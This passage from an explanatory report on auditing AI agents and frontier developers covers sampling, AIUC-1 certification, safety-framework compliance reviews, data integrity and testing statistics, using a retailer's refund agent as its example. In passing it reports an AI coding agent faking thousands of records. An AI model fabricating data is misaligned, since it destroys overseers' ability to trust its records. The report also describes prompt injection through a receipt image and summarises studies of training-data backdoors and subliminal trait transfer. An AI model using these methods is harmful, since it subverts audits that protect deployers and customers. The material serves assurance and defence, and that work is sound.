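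The auditor next takes a sample, and the result depends heavily on the list it is drawn from. If the auditor picks 60 entries at random from the approval log and finds a genuine approval behind each, up to about 4.9 percent of the log's entries could still be faulty, by the arithmetic for clean samples. The sample provides no evidence about refunds that the software never routed for approval, because those refunds are not in the log.

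To find refunds missing from the approval log, the auditor has to start from the bank's records. Suppose the log has 6,000 entries and the bank's records show 6,120 refunds above 100 dollars. No sample from the log, however large, would contain any of the missing 120. A random sample of 60 from the bank's records would have about a 70 percent chance of including at least one. The auditor can do better by matching all 6,120 payments with the log by computer. This finds every gap and takes an afternoon if both records are in decent order. Auditors learned to sample when records were on paper, but they often no longer need to for a check as simple as whether a payment has an approval.

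Random samples are more likely to catch long failures than short ones. The March outage lasted three of the period's 26 weeks, so a random sample of 60 refunds from the whole period would almost certainly include some made during the outage. If the approval step had been down for only one day, a sample of the same size would miss the failure about 72 percent of the time.

The auditor can use re-performance, which means carrying out the control again independently, to check whether the employee paid attention. Matching records can't show this. The auditor looks up the customer's order for each of the 60 approved refunds and decides afresh. If the auditor would have refused nine of them, the best estimate is that 15 percent of all the approvals were wrong, and the true figure is probably between 7 and 27 percent. The log's timestamps can also reveal inattention, for example when an employee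 approved 40 refunds in two minutes, which is too little time to look up 40 orders.

Adversarial testing covers events that may never have happened during the audit period. Testers can try to talk the agent into a refund or hide an instruction to it in a photographed receipt. They can also bypass the agent by logging in to a copy of the system with the agent's account and ordering a 400-dollar refund, as if an attacker had taken full control of the agent. If the payment software still holds the refund until an employee approves it, the auditor has good evidence that the control works, even without knowing how easily the agent can be tricked. Bypassing the agent is usually the most informative test available for a control outside the model.

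When the auditor finds a case where the control failed, the report should list it as an exception, with its dates, cause and extent. An underwriter can use a statement such as "The approval step was down from 3 to 23 March because of a failed software update, and about 700 refunds went out without approval", but not "One exception noted".

Remediation, or fixing the faults an auditor found, can require part of the audit to be repeated. Suppose that on 20 June the retailer removes the automatic approval that takes effect after 24 hours. The auditor can check the new design at once, but by 30 June will have only ten days of operation to examine. The report for January to June should still describe the old fault, and an insurer concerned about that fault would want another check in the autumn.

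### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, has a more concrete audit procedure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent in use. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, groups the standard's requirements into six domains.

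| Domain | What the audit covers | A question for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and privacy | Policies on customer data, access controls, safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training | Can a customer get the agent to reveal someone else's address? |
| Security | Adversarial testing, access controls, monitoring | Does text hidden in a receipt change what the agent pays? |
| Safety | Outside testing, monitoring, human review of flagged outputs | Who looks at a conversation in which the agent threatened a customer? |
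| Reliability | Tests for invented facts and unauthorised use of tools | Does the agent make up refund rules, or pay when nobody asked? |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, plans for failures, checks on suppliers | Who decides to switch the agent off? |
| Society | Guardrails against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security | Can a user turn the agent to writing malicious code? |

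The standard suits a company like the retailer fairly well. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, lists unsafe tool use and weak controls on escalation (handing a case to a human) among the risks the standard covers. An approval step for large refunds is a control on both risks.

The work takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. After the company and the auditor settle which agents to include, AIUC staff look for gaps in the company's policies, documents and technical safeguards. They help the company close them, then attack the agents with realistic scenarios to see whether they leak data, invent facts or misuse their tools. In the final audit, the auditor compares the evidence with the standard.

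The short timetable limits what a first certificate can show. If the retailer builds its approval step in week three and the auditor finishes in week eight, the auditor has seen the step work for five weeks at most. The certificate then provides substantial evidence about whether the control exists and how it is designed, but little about how it operates over time. A second certificate a year later could provide much more evidence about its operation.

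AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, and an outside firm audits the rest. Schellman, one such firm, says it collects audit evidence and writes the detailed report. BSI, a large certification body, calls its part an "Operational Controls Audit" in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* and says it covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC itself accredits these firms and also sells insurance for the agents it certifies.

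Sensiba says this is the only certification for agents that both requires an accredited auditor to examine the code, settings and logs in use and exposes the agent to thousands of attacks. Code and logs from the live system are much better evidence than a policy document, and thousands of attacks are a serious test. However, Sensiba sells these audits, and Zeltser notes that a company can satisfy some of the controls under Safety and Society with documents alone. Both statements can be true because the evidence differs from control to control, so an underwriter should read the report one control at a time to find out which ones the auditor saw working. The number of attacks means little without the number that succeeded and a description of how varied the attacks were.

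The choice of agent is the weakest point. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and with which tools and data. Schellman reports that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. This is sensible, but a company in a hurry for a certificate has a reason to start with the safest. The retailer could certify its voucher agent and truthfully tell customers that it holds an AIUC-1 certificate. *What is AIUC-1*, a page by the consultancy CompliancePoint, claims that a certificate shows that an organisation "takes AI governance seriously", but a certificate that left out the riskiest agent would show something closer to the opposite.

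AIUC repeats the adversarial tests every quarter and the full audit every year. Most certification schemes test less often, and a quarterly schedule suits a technology in which models change every few months. But if the retailer passes in early January and switches to another model a week later, its agent may run on the new model for nearly three months before the next test. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement for audits of frontier developers, in which each finding states its assumptions and lapses automatically when one of them stops being true. Under that arrangement, a finding about the refund agent that assumed a specific model version would expire on the day of the switch.

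AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, and a July 2026 revision dealt with coding agents, which write and run software. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while Zeltser cites more than 50. Frequent revision keeps the tests close to current attacks, but two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements. A buyer of a coding agent, in particular, should check whether its certificate predates the July revision.

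The AICPA is piloting a certification with AIUC that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The SOC 2 auditor examines general controls such as logins, and the AIUC-1 tests add evidence of how the agent reacts under attack.

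"Comprehensive" is a strong word for the joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering. The SOC 2 report might cover a retailer's website from January to June, while the AIUC-1 tests cover one version of its chat agent in May. Neither would cover the retailer's phone line. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article about the White House's agreement with AI developers, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, calls the joint offering a promising step. She also warns that if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Her warning is more persuasive than her praise because Schellman has a commercial interest in the offering.

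### Whether frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks

Frontier developers have mostly written their own criteria. Their safety frameworks set out how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of control over a model. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues, who describe how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its framework. They call this check a compliance review. In an adequacy review, the reviewer instead asks whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough for the risk.

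Outsiders can do part of an adequacy review using only published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such a review can assess what a company has promised, but checking whether it keeps those promises requires access to its records and staff.

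A compliance review works only if the company could fail it. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some of its decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with that sentence whether or not it consulted any experts. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially", and OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative". The companies had legitimate reasons to be vague, since they were writing rules for systems that did not exist yet. But such wording leaves a reviewer little to test, and Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments may become box-ticking.

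Vague commitments can also make a less careful developer look better in a compliance review than a more careful one. Suppose one developer promises to repeat its biological-weapons tests within 30 days of each major model update, and once takes 36 days. Another promises to test "regularly, as appropriate" and tests once in two years. The reviewer reports an exception at the first developer and none at the second. If regulators or insurers reward clean compliance reviews without reading the framework, they give developers a reason to promise less.

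Homewood and colleagues suggest two ways to turn broad commitments into something a reviewer can check, one of which is a list of controls. In their mock example, the objective is that a safety case stays accurate after the company releases the model. The company appoints two people to monitor it, keeps an escalation plan for the engineer on call, sorts user feedback, reviews possible threats every quarter and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each item yes or no. This is a large improvement on grading the objective directly, because two reviewers would probably reach the same marks. Yet none of the five controls requires anyone to compare the safety case with how the model behaves, so a company could earn five yeses with a safety case that is wrong. A good reviewer would want a sixth control that requires this comparison.

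The other way is to grade the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. Suppose a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, which companies often choose as their target, it makes forecasts consistently and uses them in its decisions. It does not have to measure their accuracy until the fourth level, and they do not have to be very good until the fifth. A company could therefore reach the third level with forecasts that are consistently wrong.

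Compliance reviews also vary widely in effort. In the smallest version Homewood and colleagues outline, a large accounting firm reads sources such as organisation charts and board minutes and grades the framework as it stands, and the company announces that a review took place. In the fullest version, accountants and subject experts test a detailed list of controls every year, with access to staff, internal messages, system logs and the models themselves. The company publishes a summary and gives important outsiders the details. Homewood and colleagues say that board minutes and charts alone give only limited assurance of compliance, because they record what managers intended. Interviews can reveal more, since employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because they would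 all gain financially from a successful release.

The wording of a framework can determine whether an outside review happens at all. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for an independent review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the capability condition as a very high bar. Anthropic could therefore go a long time without an outside review and still comply with its policy. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic gave up some control over the decision by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A compliance reviewer could check whether the Trust had been free to use these powers, which would be more informative than checking a condition that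 was never met.

Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers list the commitments that need more precise wording, and that companies replace statements that use "may" with if-then commitments, which name the event that triggers a duty. Reviewers can also report that a commitment is too vague for them to determine whether the company complied. A developer would be uncomfortable publishing that finding, but a regulator would learn more from it than from a pass.

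### Which controls an audit can settle

Audits come closest to certainty when they test hard limits in ordinary software, such as a 500-dollar cap on an agent's payments. The auditor tries to pay 501 dollars through every channel, reads the relevant code and checks who can change it. If the software blocks every attempt, an insurer can rely on the limit until someone alters the software. The ability to halt a system is nearly as easy to test if the company agrees to a drill, in which the auditor, without warning, asks the duty manager to stop the agent and times how long payments continue.

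Some controls leave good evidence that they were carried out but poor evidence of how well. An auditor can prove that a committee met before each release, but the minutes may not show whether it had the power to block one. The best sign that it did is a release it delayed. If it approved all 20 versions without changes, the products may have been excellent or the committee may be a formality, and the auditor would need to re-examine a few of its decisions to find out which. Incident response is even harder to assess if the company had no incidents that year. A drill helps, but staff usually know it is a drill and may respond differently than they would to a real incident.

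Audits establish the least about filters and other controls that depend on a model's judgement. An auditor can measure how often a filter stops known attacks, but attackers will later try new ones. An insurer can accept this uncertainty if a hard limit caps the damage from attacks that get through. At the retailer, for example, an attacker who fools both the filter and the agent still needs approval for any refund above 100 dollars. A frontier developer whose filter is the main barrier between a user and instructions for a weapon has no comparable cap, so the same uncertainty matters far more.

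For almost every kind of control, the auditor also relies on records that the company's own systems produced. For example, a match between payments and approvals is convincing only if nobody added approvals afterwards. Bank records provide an independent check on the payments, but few outsiders keep a copy of a company's prompts, test results or training data.

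## Audits of data integrity

Matching the retailer's refunds with its approval log proves little unless the log has integrity. Data have integrity when their records correctly describe what they are and where they came from, and nobody has altered them without authorisation.

Data also shape an AI system's behaviour. Suppose the retailer adapted the outside developer's model by training it further on 20,000 past complaints, each labelled with the refund that was due. The retailer tests every new version on 1,000 other complaints. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the refund policy in a folder of documents, and the software logs the agent's actions. An auditor may have to examine the training data, test data, documents the agent retrieves and logs, because tampering with any of them could mislead the insurer.

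### Intact data can still be bad data

Integrity is easy to confuse with other properties that people want from data, but the 20,000 complaints could be fully intact and have none of those properties.

| Property | What it means | How intact complaints could fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | The data are correct and fit for their purpose | Clerks entered wrong refund amounts in 2023, and the file preserves their mistakes exactly |
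| Representativeness | The data resemble the cases the system will meet | Every complaint came through the website, but the agent also works by phone |
| Privacy | The company handles personal details properly | Some customers gave medical reasons for returning goods, and nobody removed them |
| Lawful acquisition | The company had the right to collect and use the data | A broker copied some of the complaints from a competitor's site without permission |

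Correcting data can improve their quality but harm their integrity. If an employee corrects wrong amounts from 2023 without recording the changes, the amounts become accurate, but the file no longer matches its history. The employee should record each correction and keep the old values.

Drug manufacturing has an established definition of data integrity. Drug regulators often have little besides a factory's own records for judging whether a batch is safe, and they expect those records to have nine attributes, known as ALCOA+. The acronym stands for the first five, and the plus sign for the other four.

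| Attribute | In the retailer's approval log |
| --- | --- |
| Attributable | Each entry names the employee who approved the refund, not a shared "support" login |
| Legible | A reader two years later can still tell what the code "R7" meant |
| Contemporaneous | The software writes the entry at the moment of approval, not at the end of the week |
| Original | The auditor gets the log itself or a verified copy, not a retyped spreadsheet |
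| Accurate | A refund of 180 dollars appears as 180 dollars |
| Complete | Rejected and repeated requests stay in the log |
| Consistent | Dates and sequence agree, so no approval comes after its payment |
| Enduring | The log survives for as long as anyone may need it |
| Available | Staff can produce it when an auditor or insurer asks |

ALCOA+ is somewhat broader than data integrity in the narrow sense, because its "accurate" attribute covers part of data quality. It suits logs and test results well, because staff and software create them one event at a time. It is a poor fit for training text from the web, since nobody can say who wrote each of a billion pages or whether each one is true. An auditor can still apply the attributes to the collection process by checking who downloaded the pages, when, from which addresses, and what they discarded.

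### How auditors check data

An auditor usually begins with the provenance records, which document where a dataset came from and every change since. For the retailer's complaints, these records should list the source, the collection date, the terms of use and each later step, such as removing duplicates or adding labels. The auditor then picks a finished training example and traces it back to the customer's original message. If the customer asked for 53 dollars but the example has 35, an error occurred along the way, and the records should help the auditor find where.

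The auditor then needs to know that the file being examined is the one the company used. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single comma produces an unrelated string. If the file's hash on 30 June matches its hash from 1 January, the two versions are almost certainly identical. But anyone who can edit the file can also compute a new hash, so someone who cannot edit it, such as the auditor, should keep the January hash. A digital signature also identifies whoever held the signing key. Neither technique shows whether the file was sound in January, because a company can hash and sign a dataset full of errors.

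Access and change logs record what happened between the two dates. The auditor compares the people who could change the data with the people who did, and looks for an approved reason for each change. In a well-designed log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so deleting an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The AI agent should not have permission to write to the log directly, because agents can fabricate data, as Replit's coding agent did when it faked thousands of records.

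Reconciling the training set with its source catches records that never arrived. Suppose the training set holds 20,000 complaints, but the retailer's archive holds 21,500 for the same period. The missing 1,500 are those in which customers threatened to sue, which the legal department stored separately. A hash would not have exposed the gap, because the file was already incomplete when the retailer created it.

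Checking labels requires human judgement. The auditor draws 400 complaints at random, has two experienced clerks work out the right refund for each without seeing the label, and settles their disagreements. If 24 labels are wrong, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 4 and 9 percent. Sampling works well here because the errors are common.

Auditors also need to check whether test data leaked into the training set. A model can score well on questions it was trained on by reproducing the answers. The refund agent got 30 of its 1,000 test complaints wrong, or 3 percent. Suppose 400 of those complaints were also in the training set, and the agent got only two of them wrong. It then got 28 of the other 600 wrong, or 4.7 percent. Software finds exact copies quickly and near copies with more effort, but it can miss a translation or a loose paraphrase. The retailer's auditor also cannot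 search the outside developer's training data, so the auditor would not detect leakage there.

Documents that the agent retrieves can change. If a customer disputes an answer from 12 May, the retailer has to show which version of the refund policy the agent read that day. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, recommend a run record that nobody can alter afterwards, containing the model version, settings, prompt, retrieved material, tool calls and output. They also warn that reconstructing a document does not prove it was genuine. If an attacker had put a false policy in the folder, the retailer could recover it perfectly and still mislead its auditor. The record therefore also has to show where each document came from and whether any scanner flagged it.

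Leung and colleagues discuss two reasons why complete logs are hard to get. The outside developer holds some of the records, including the history of the model's training data, and the retailer can demand them only if its contract gives it that right. The logs also contain personal data, which privacy law discourages companies from keeping indefinitely. Leung and colleagues suggest replacing names with codes, storing the key to those codes separately, and basing the retention period on how long someone has to bring a claim. Logs kept this way can serve as evidence in insurance claims and investigations.

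### Labels on public datasets

Developers often train on datasets that other people have assembled, copied and repackaged several times. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), legal and machine-learning experts traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections back to the terms their creators had set. They then compared those terms with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers look for data. On each site, about 70 percent of the datasets had no licence label. Tracing them by hand cut the share without a known licence to about 30 percent.

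Some labels were also wrong, often because the person who uploaded a dataset had mistaken the licence for the accompanying code for a licence on the data. The creators of 432 datasets had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face showed some such restriction for only 93 of these. It gave no licence for 217 and listed the other 122 as open to commercial use. (Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence, and whether that ban binds third parties is in dispute.)

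A dataset's licence label can be correct even when the sources of its data carry further restrictions. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets and also examined the terms of the original sources. Only 25 percent of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8 percent of the text by volume had at least one source whose terms restricted commercial use. Often that source was a commercial AI model that had generated the text. The law is unsettled on whether developers must obey such terms, and the paper does not resolve the question.

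Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced permissive licences through 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. These licences let anyone reuse a work as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the datasets labelled with such a licence, 96.5 percent lacked the full licence text. Of the applications built on models with complete notices, only 5.75 percent kept those notices.

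A missing licence file is a less serious fault than a wrong licence, since the creator may well have meant the data to be free. None of the three studies tested whether anyone had altered the data, but they show that an auditor can't treat a platform's label as a provenance record. To find out where a public dataset came from, an auditor has to go back to the source. Mahari and colleagues did this and still could not find a licence for almost a third of the datasets.

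### Planted documents

Random sampling is good at finding common errors but nearly useless for detecting a few deliberately planted documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large datasets hard to poison. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

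Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this experiment, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

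Suppose an auditor draws 100,000 documents at random from a billion, and 250 of the billion are planted. Each planted document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that at least one is there is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^250 ≈ 2.5%

For a 95 percent chance, the auditor has to draw a fraction *f* of all the documents such that:

1 − (1 − f)^250 = 0.95

f ≈ 1.2%

That comes to about 12 million documents. At one minute per document, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 100 years to read them all, and would have to recognise any planted document within that minute.

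A clean sample of 100,000 documents shows only that more than about 0.003 percent of the full set is unlikely to be bad, by the usual bound for samples without failures. In a billion documents, 0.003 percent is 30,000, or 120 times as many as the experiment needed. Expressing materiality as a percentage creates the same problem. A requirement that 99.99 percent of a billion documents come from verified sources still allows up to 100,000 unverified ones.

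Scanning every document with software helps more than reading a larger sample. A filter that caught 90 percent of the 250 planted documents would miss 25, well below the 100 that proved too few in the experiment. It might also wrongly flag a million harmless documents, but a developer with a billion could discard those with little loss. The filter would work less well against an attacker who expected it and disguised the documents or planted more of them. An auditor can therefore learn more from testing the filter than from reading a sample of the documents it let through.

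The practical danger of the 250 documents is still uncertain. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and earlier research on this is inconclusive.

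They did find the same pattern when they planted examples in that later stage. The number of planted examples largely determined whether a model would comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The retailer's own training on complaints is a small version of this stage. The retailer has an advantage over the developer here, because one person could read all 20,000 complaints in about two months.

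### Data that look harmless

Even reading all the training data would not catch data whose effect on a model has no visible cause in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the "teacher", an instruction such as to love cats, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a second model, the "student", on the numbers. The student sometimes picked up the preference and named cats as its favourite animal. They saw this reliably with several OpenAI models, but not when the teacher and student had different underlying models.

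An auditor who read those numbers would find nothing wrong, because no single sequence has anything to do with cats. The auditor needs a provenance record that shows which model generated the data and what instructions it had. Such records are becoming more important as developers train on more machine-written text. Longpre and colleagues found that the volume of synthetic text in their datasets rose from less than 0.1 percent of the volume from web encyclopaedias in 2020 to 10 percent by 2024.

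The effect seems to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights anyone can download and found the effect only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. When they retrained the whole model, the effect disappeared. It also faded when the standing instructions during testing differed from those during training. A model with no special training mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in as much as 50.4 percent of answers with the training instructions, but only 12.9 percent without them.

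Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to pass traits between models. That is fairly reassuring for a developer that retrains whole models, but less so for the retailer, which would probably use a cheap method such as LoRA and give its agent the same standing instructions in training and in use. An auditor who tested the agent without those instructions might miss the trait. The explanation also may not cover the models that customers adapt through OpenAI's service, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how it trains them.

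### Verifying what a model was trained on

An auditor who has examined a dataset thoroughly still has to establish that the developer trained the model on it. The developer could show the auditor a clean dataset and train on another. Repeating the whole training run would settle the matter, at the price of the original computing bill. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose something cheaper:

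1. The developer computes a hash of the dataset and derives from it both the model's random starting weights and the order in which training uses the data. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different order, so the developer can't easily train first and pick a presentable dataset later.
2. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The auditor receives them together with the data and the code.
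3. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer claims to have used just before it.
4. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints and repeats the training for any suspicious interval.

The third step uses a quirk of language models. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. For a training example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define:

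memorisation(d, W) = average loss of W on unseen text − loss of W on d

If the developer is honest, the model's memorisation of each batch of data jumps at the checkpoint right after that batch. The jump is missing or too small if the developer made up the checkpoint or skipped the data.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They tested only 1 percent of the training examples, so the audit took about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training run, not counting any intervals that the auditor repeats. They could tell when the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data it claimed to have used.

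Hidden additions were harder to find. When researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5 percent of the data in one of the 18 intervals, the memorisation test did not detect it, because an auditor cannot test for undisclosed text. However, the weights changed more than usual in that interval, and repeating the training exposed the addition.

The method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals, and Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It could therefore help test a developer's claim that it did not train on a large undisclosed collection of biology papers, but it would miss 250 planted documents. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the training data in advance. Frontier developers now rely heavily on that kind of training.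 The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to the weights and data that developers guard most closely.

### What the rules require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't one. James Davenport, who leads the European standards group for this article, quotes its central requirement in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). Training, validation and test data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits that qualification and states only that the data must be free of errors. An auditor who applied the summary would fail companies that obey the law.

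Most of Article 10 of the EU AI Act concerns the quality and representativeness of data. Its requirement closest to data integrity is that companies have suitable practices for data collection and "the origin of data" (activeMind.legal, *Article 10*). For personal data, those practices must also cover the original purpose of collection. If a company builds a high-risk system without training a model on data, these rules apply only to its test data, according to RGPD.com's *Article 10*. The Act's separate provision on cybersecurity covers deliberate poisoning of training data.

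None of this binds companies yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The amendments also give companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should ease one conflict between privacy and representativeness, since it is hard to check whether data underrepresent a group without knowing who belongs to it.

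Auditors also lack an official standard for Article 10. Under the Act, a company is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

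Companies can use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series in the meantime. Its five main parts, published in 2024 and 2025, cover terminology, data quality measures, requirements and a process for managing data quality, and governance. A company might use the series to choose measures, such as the share of missing values or wrong labels, and then set its own targets. An auditor can check the data against those targets, though the company can choose lenient ones. Following the series also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with Article 10.

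American insurance regulators examine the AI that insurers themselves use, for example to set prices. In 2023 their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin that, according to Leung and colleagues, sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing, monitoring and oversight of outside suppliers. The association has since drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for state examiners, and twelve states agreed to pilot it in 2026. One questionnaire covers the types of data in an insurer's models and whether they came from the insurer or a supplier. Insurers supply the answers themselves, so an examiner who wants evidence of data integrity still has to compare them with the underlying records.

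### Custody, content and effect

An auditor who reports having "verified the training data" could mean three different things. The first is proof of custody, which establishes that a file is the one the company collected from a known source on a known date, and that only authorised people have changed it since. With signatures, protected logs and hashes held by a third party, an auditor can be nearly certain of this, even for a billion documents.

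Proof of content establishes what the data contain. It can be strong for anything common, such as wrong labels, and for anything software can search for exactly, such as copies of test questions. It is weak for a small number of disguised documents. Good custody makes it harder to insert such documents after collection, but it does not protect against documents that were already on the web when the developer downloaded the data.

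Proof of effect establishes what the data did to the model, which neither of the other proofs can do. The number sequences from the cat-loving teacher could have had a flawless chain of custody and matched their label exactly, and an auditor would still have to examine the model to find their effect.

The retailer could give its insurer good proof of who has handled its 20,000 complaints and what they contain. It has no such proof for the outside developer's training data, which probably shaped the agent far more. For those data, the insurer has to rely on the developer's word and on tests of the finished agent.

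## What testing can show about a model's future behaviour

A test of the finished agent shows how it answered certain messages on certain days, but the insurer's policy covers messages that customers have not written yet. The evidence supports the claim (the second premise) only if the tested messages are a good guide to the untested ones. The claim remains true (the fourth premise) only if the agent now in use behaves like the one the auditor tested.

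### How many clean trials are enough

If *n* random trials produce no failures, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The retailer's agent handles about 200 refunds a day, or 73,000 a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them at 200 refunds a day | Failures at the retailer at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 73 a year |
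| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months | 7 a year |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 41 years | 1 in about 14 years |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 is probably enough for the retailer, because the payment software limits each of those seven bad refunds to 500 dollars. But a chat service that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day even at a failure rate of one in a million. Even one failure may be too many if it gives someone usable instructions for a weapon.

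Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing alone cannot establish reliability as high as some uses demand. One of their examples was the requirement that an airliner's systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Suppose a system has run for *t₀* hours without failing, and an observer had no opinion about it beforehand. Then:

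chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure must first observe a billion such hours, which takes about 114,000 years. The same formula applies to conversations. After three million conversations without a failure, the chance that the chat service gets through a day of 100 million without one is 3/103, or about 3 percent.

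Observers do have opinions about a system before testing it, often for good reasons, and Littlewood and Strigini allow for this. In the simplest version of their formula, a favourable opinion adds *b* hours to *t₀*, as if the observer had already watched the system run cleanly for that long. But for even odds that the system will run cleanly for another million hours after a 1,000-hour test, *b* has to be 999,000, so a thousandth of the confidence comes from the test and the rest from the observer's prior opinion.

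An observer could base such a strong opinion on the developer's track record or on a mathematical proof. If all *n* of a developer's earlier models were safe, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will be safe at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again for an observer with no prior opinion. After ten safe models, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next is unsafe. Even this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Proof tools have improved enormously since 1993, and a proof about the retailer's payment software could be very useful. But nobody has the mathematical definition of harmful advice that a proof about the model would need.

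Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a careful auditor restarts the count of failure-free trials after each fix.

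Their best advice was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need the software to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate equipment. The retailer's 500-dollar limit likewise reduces the need for reliable software.

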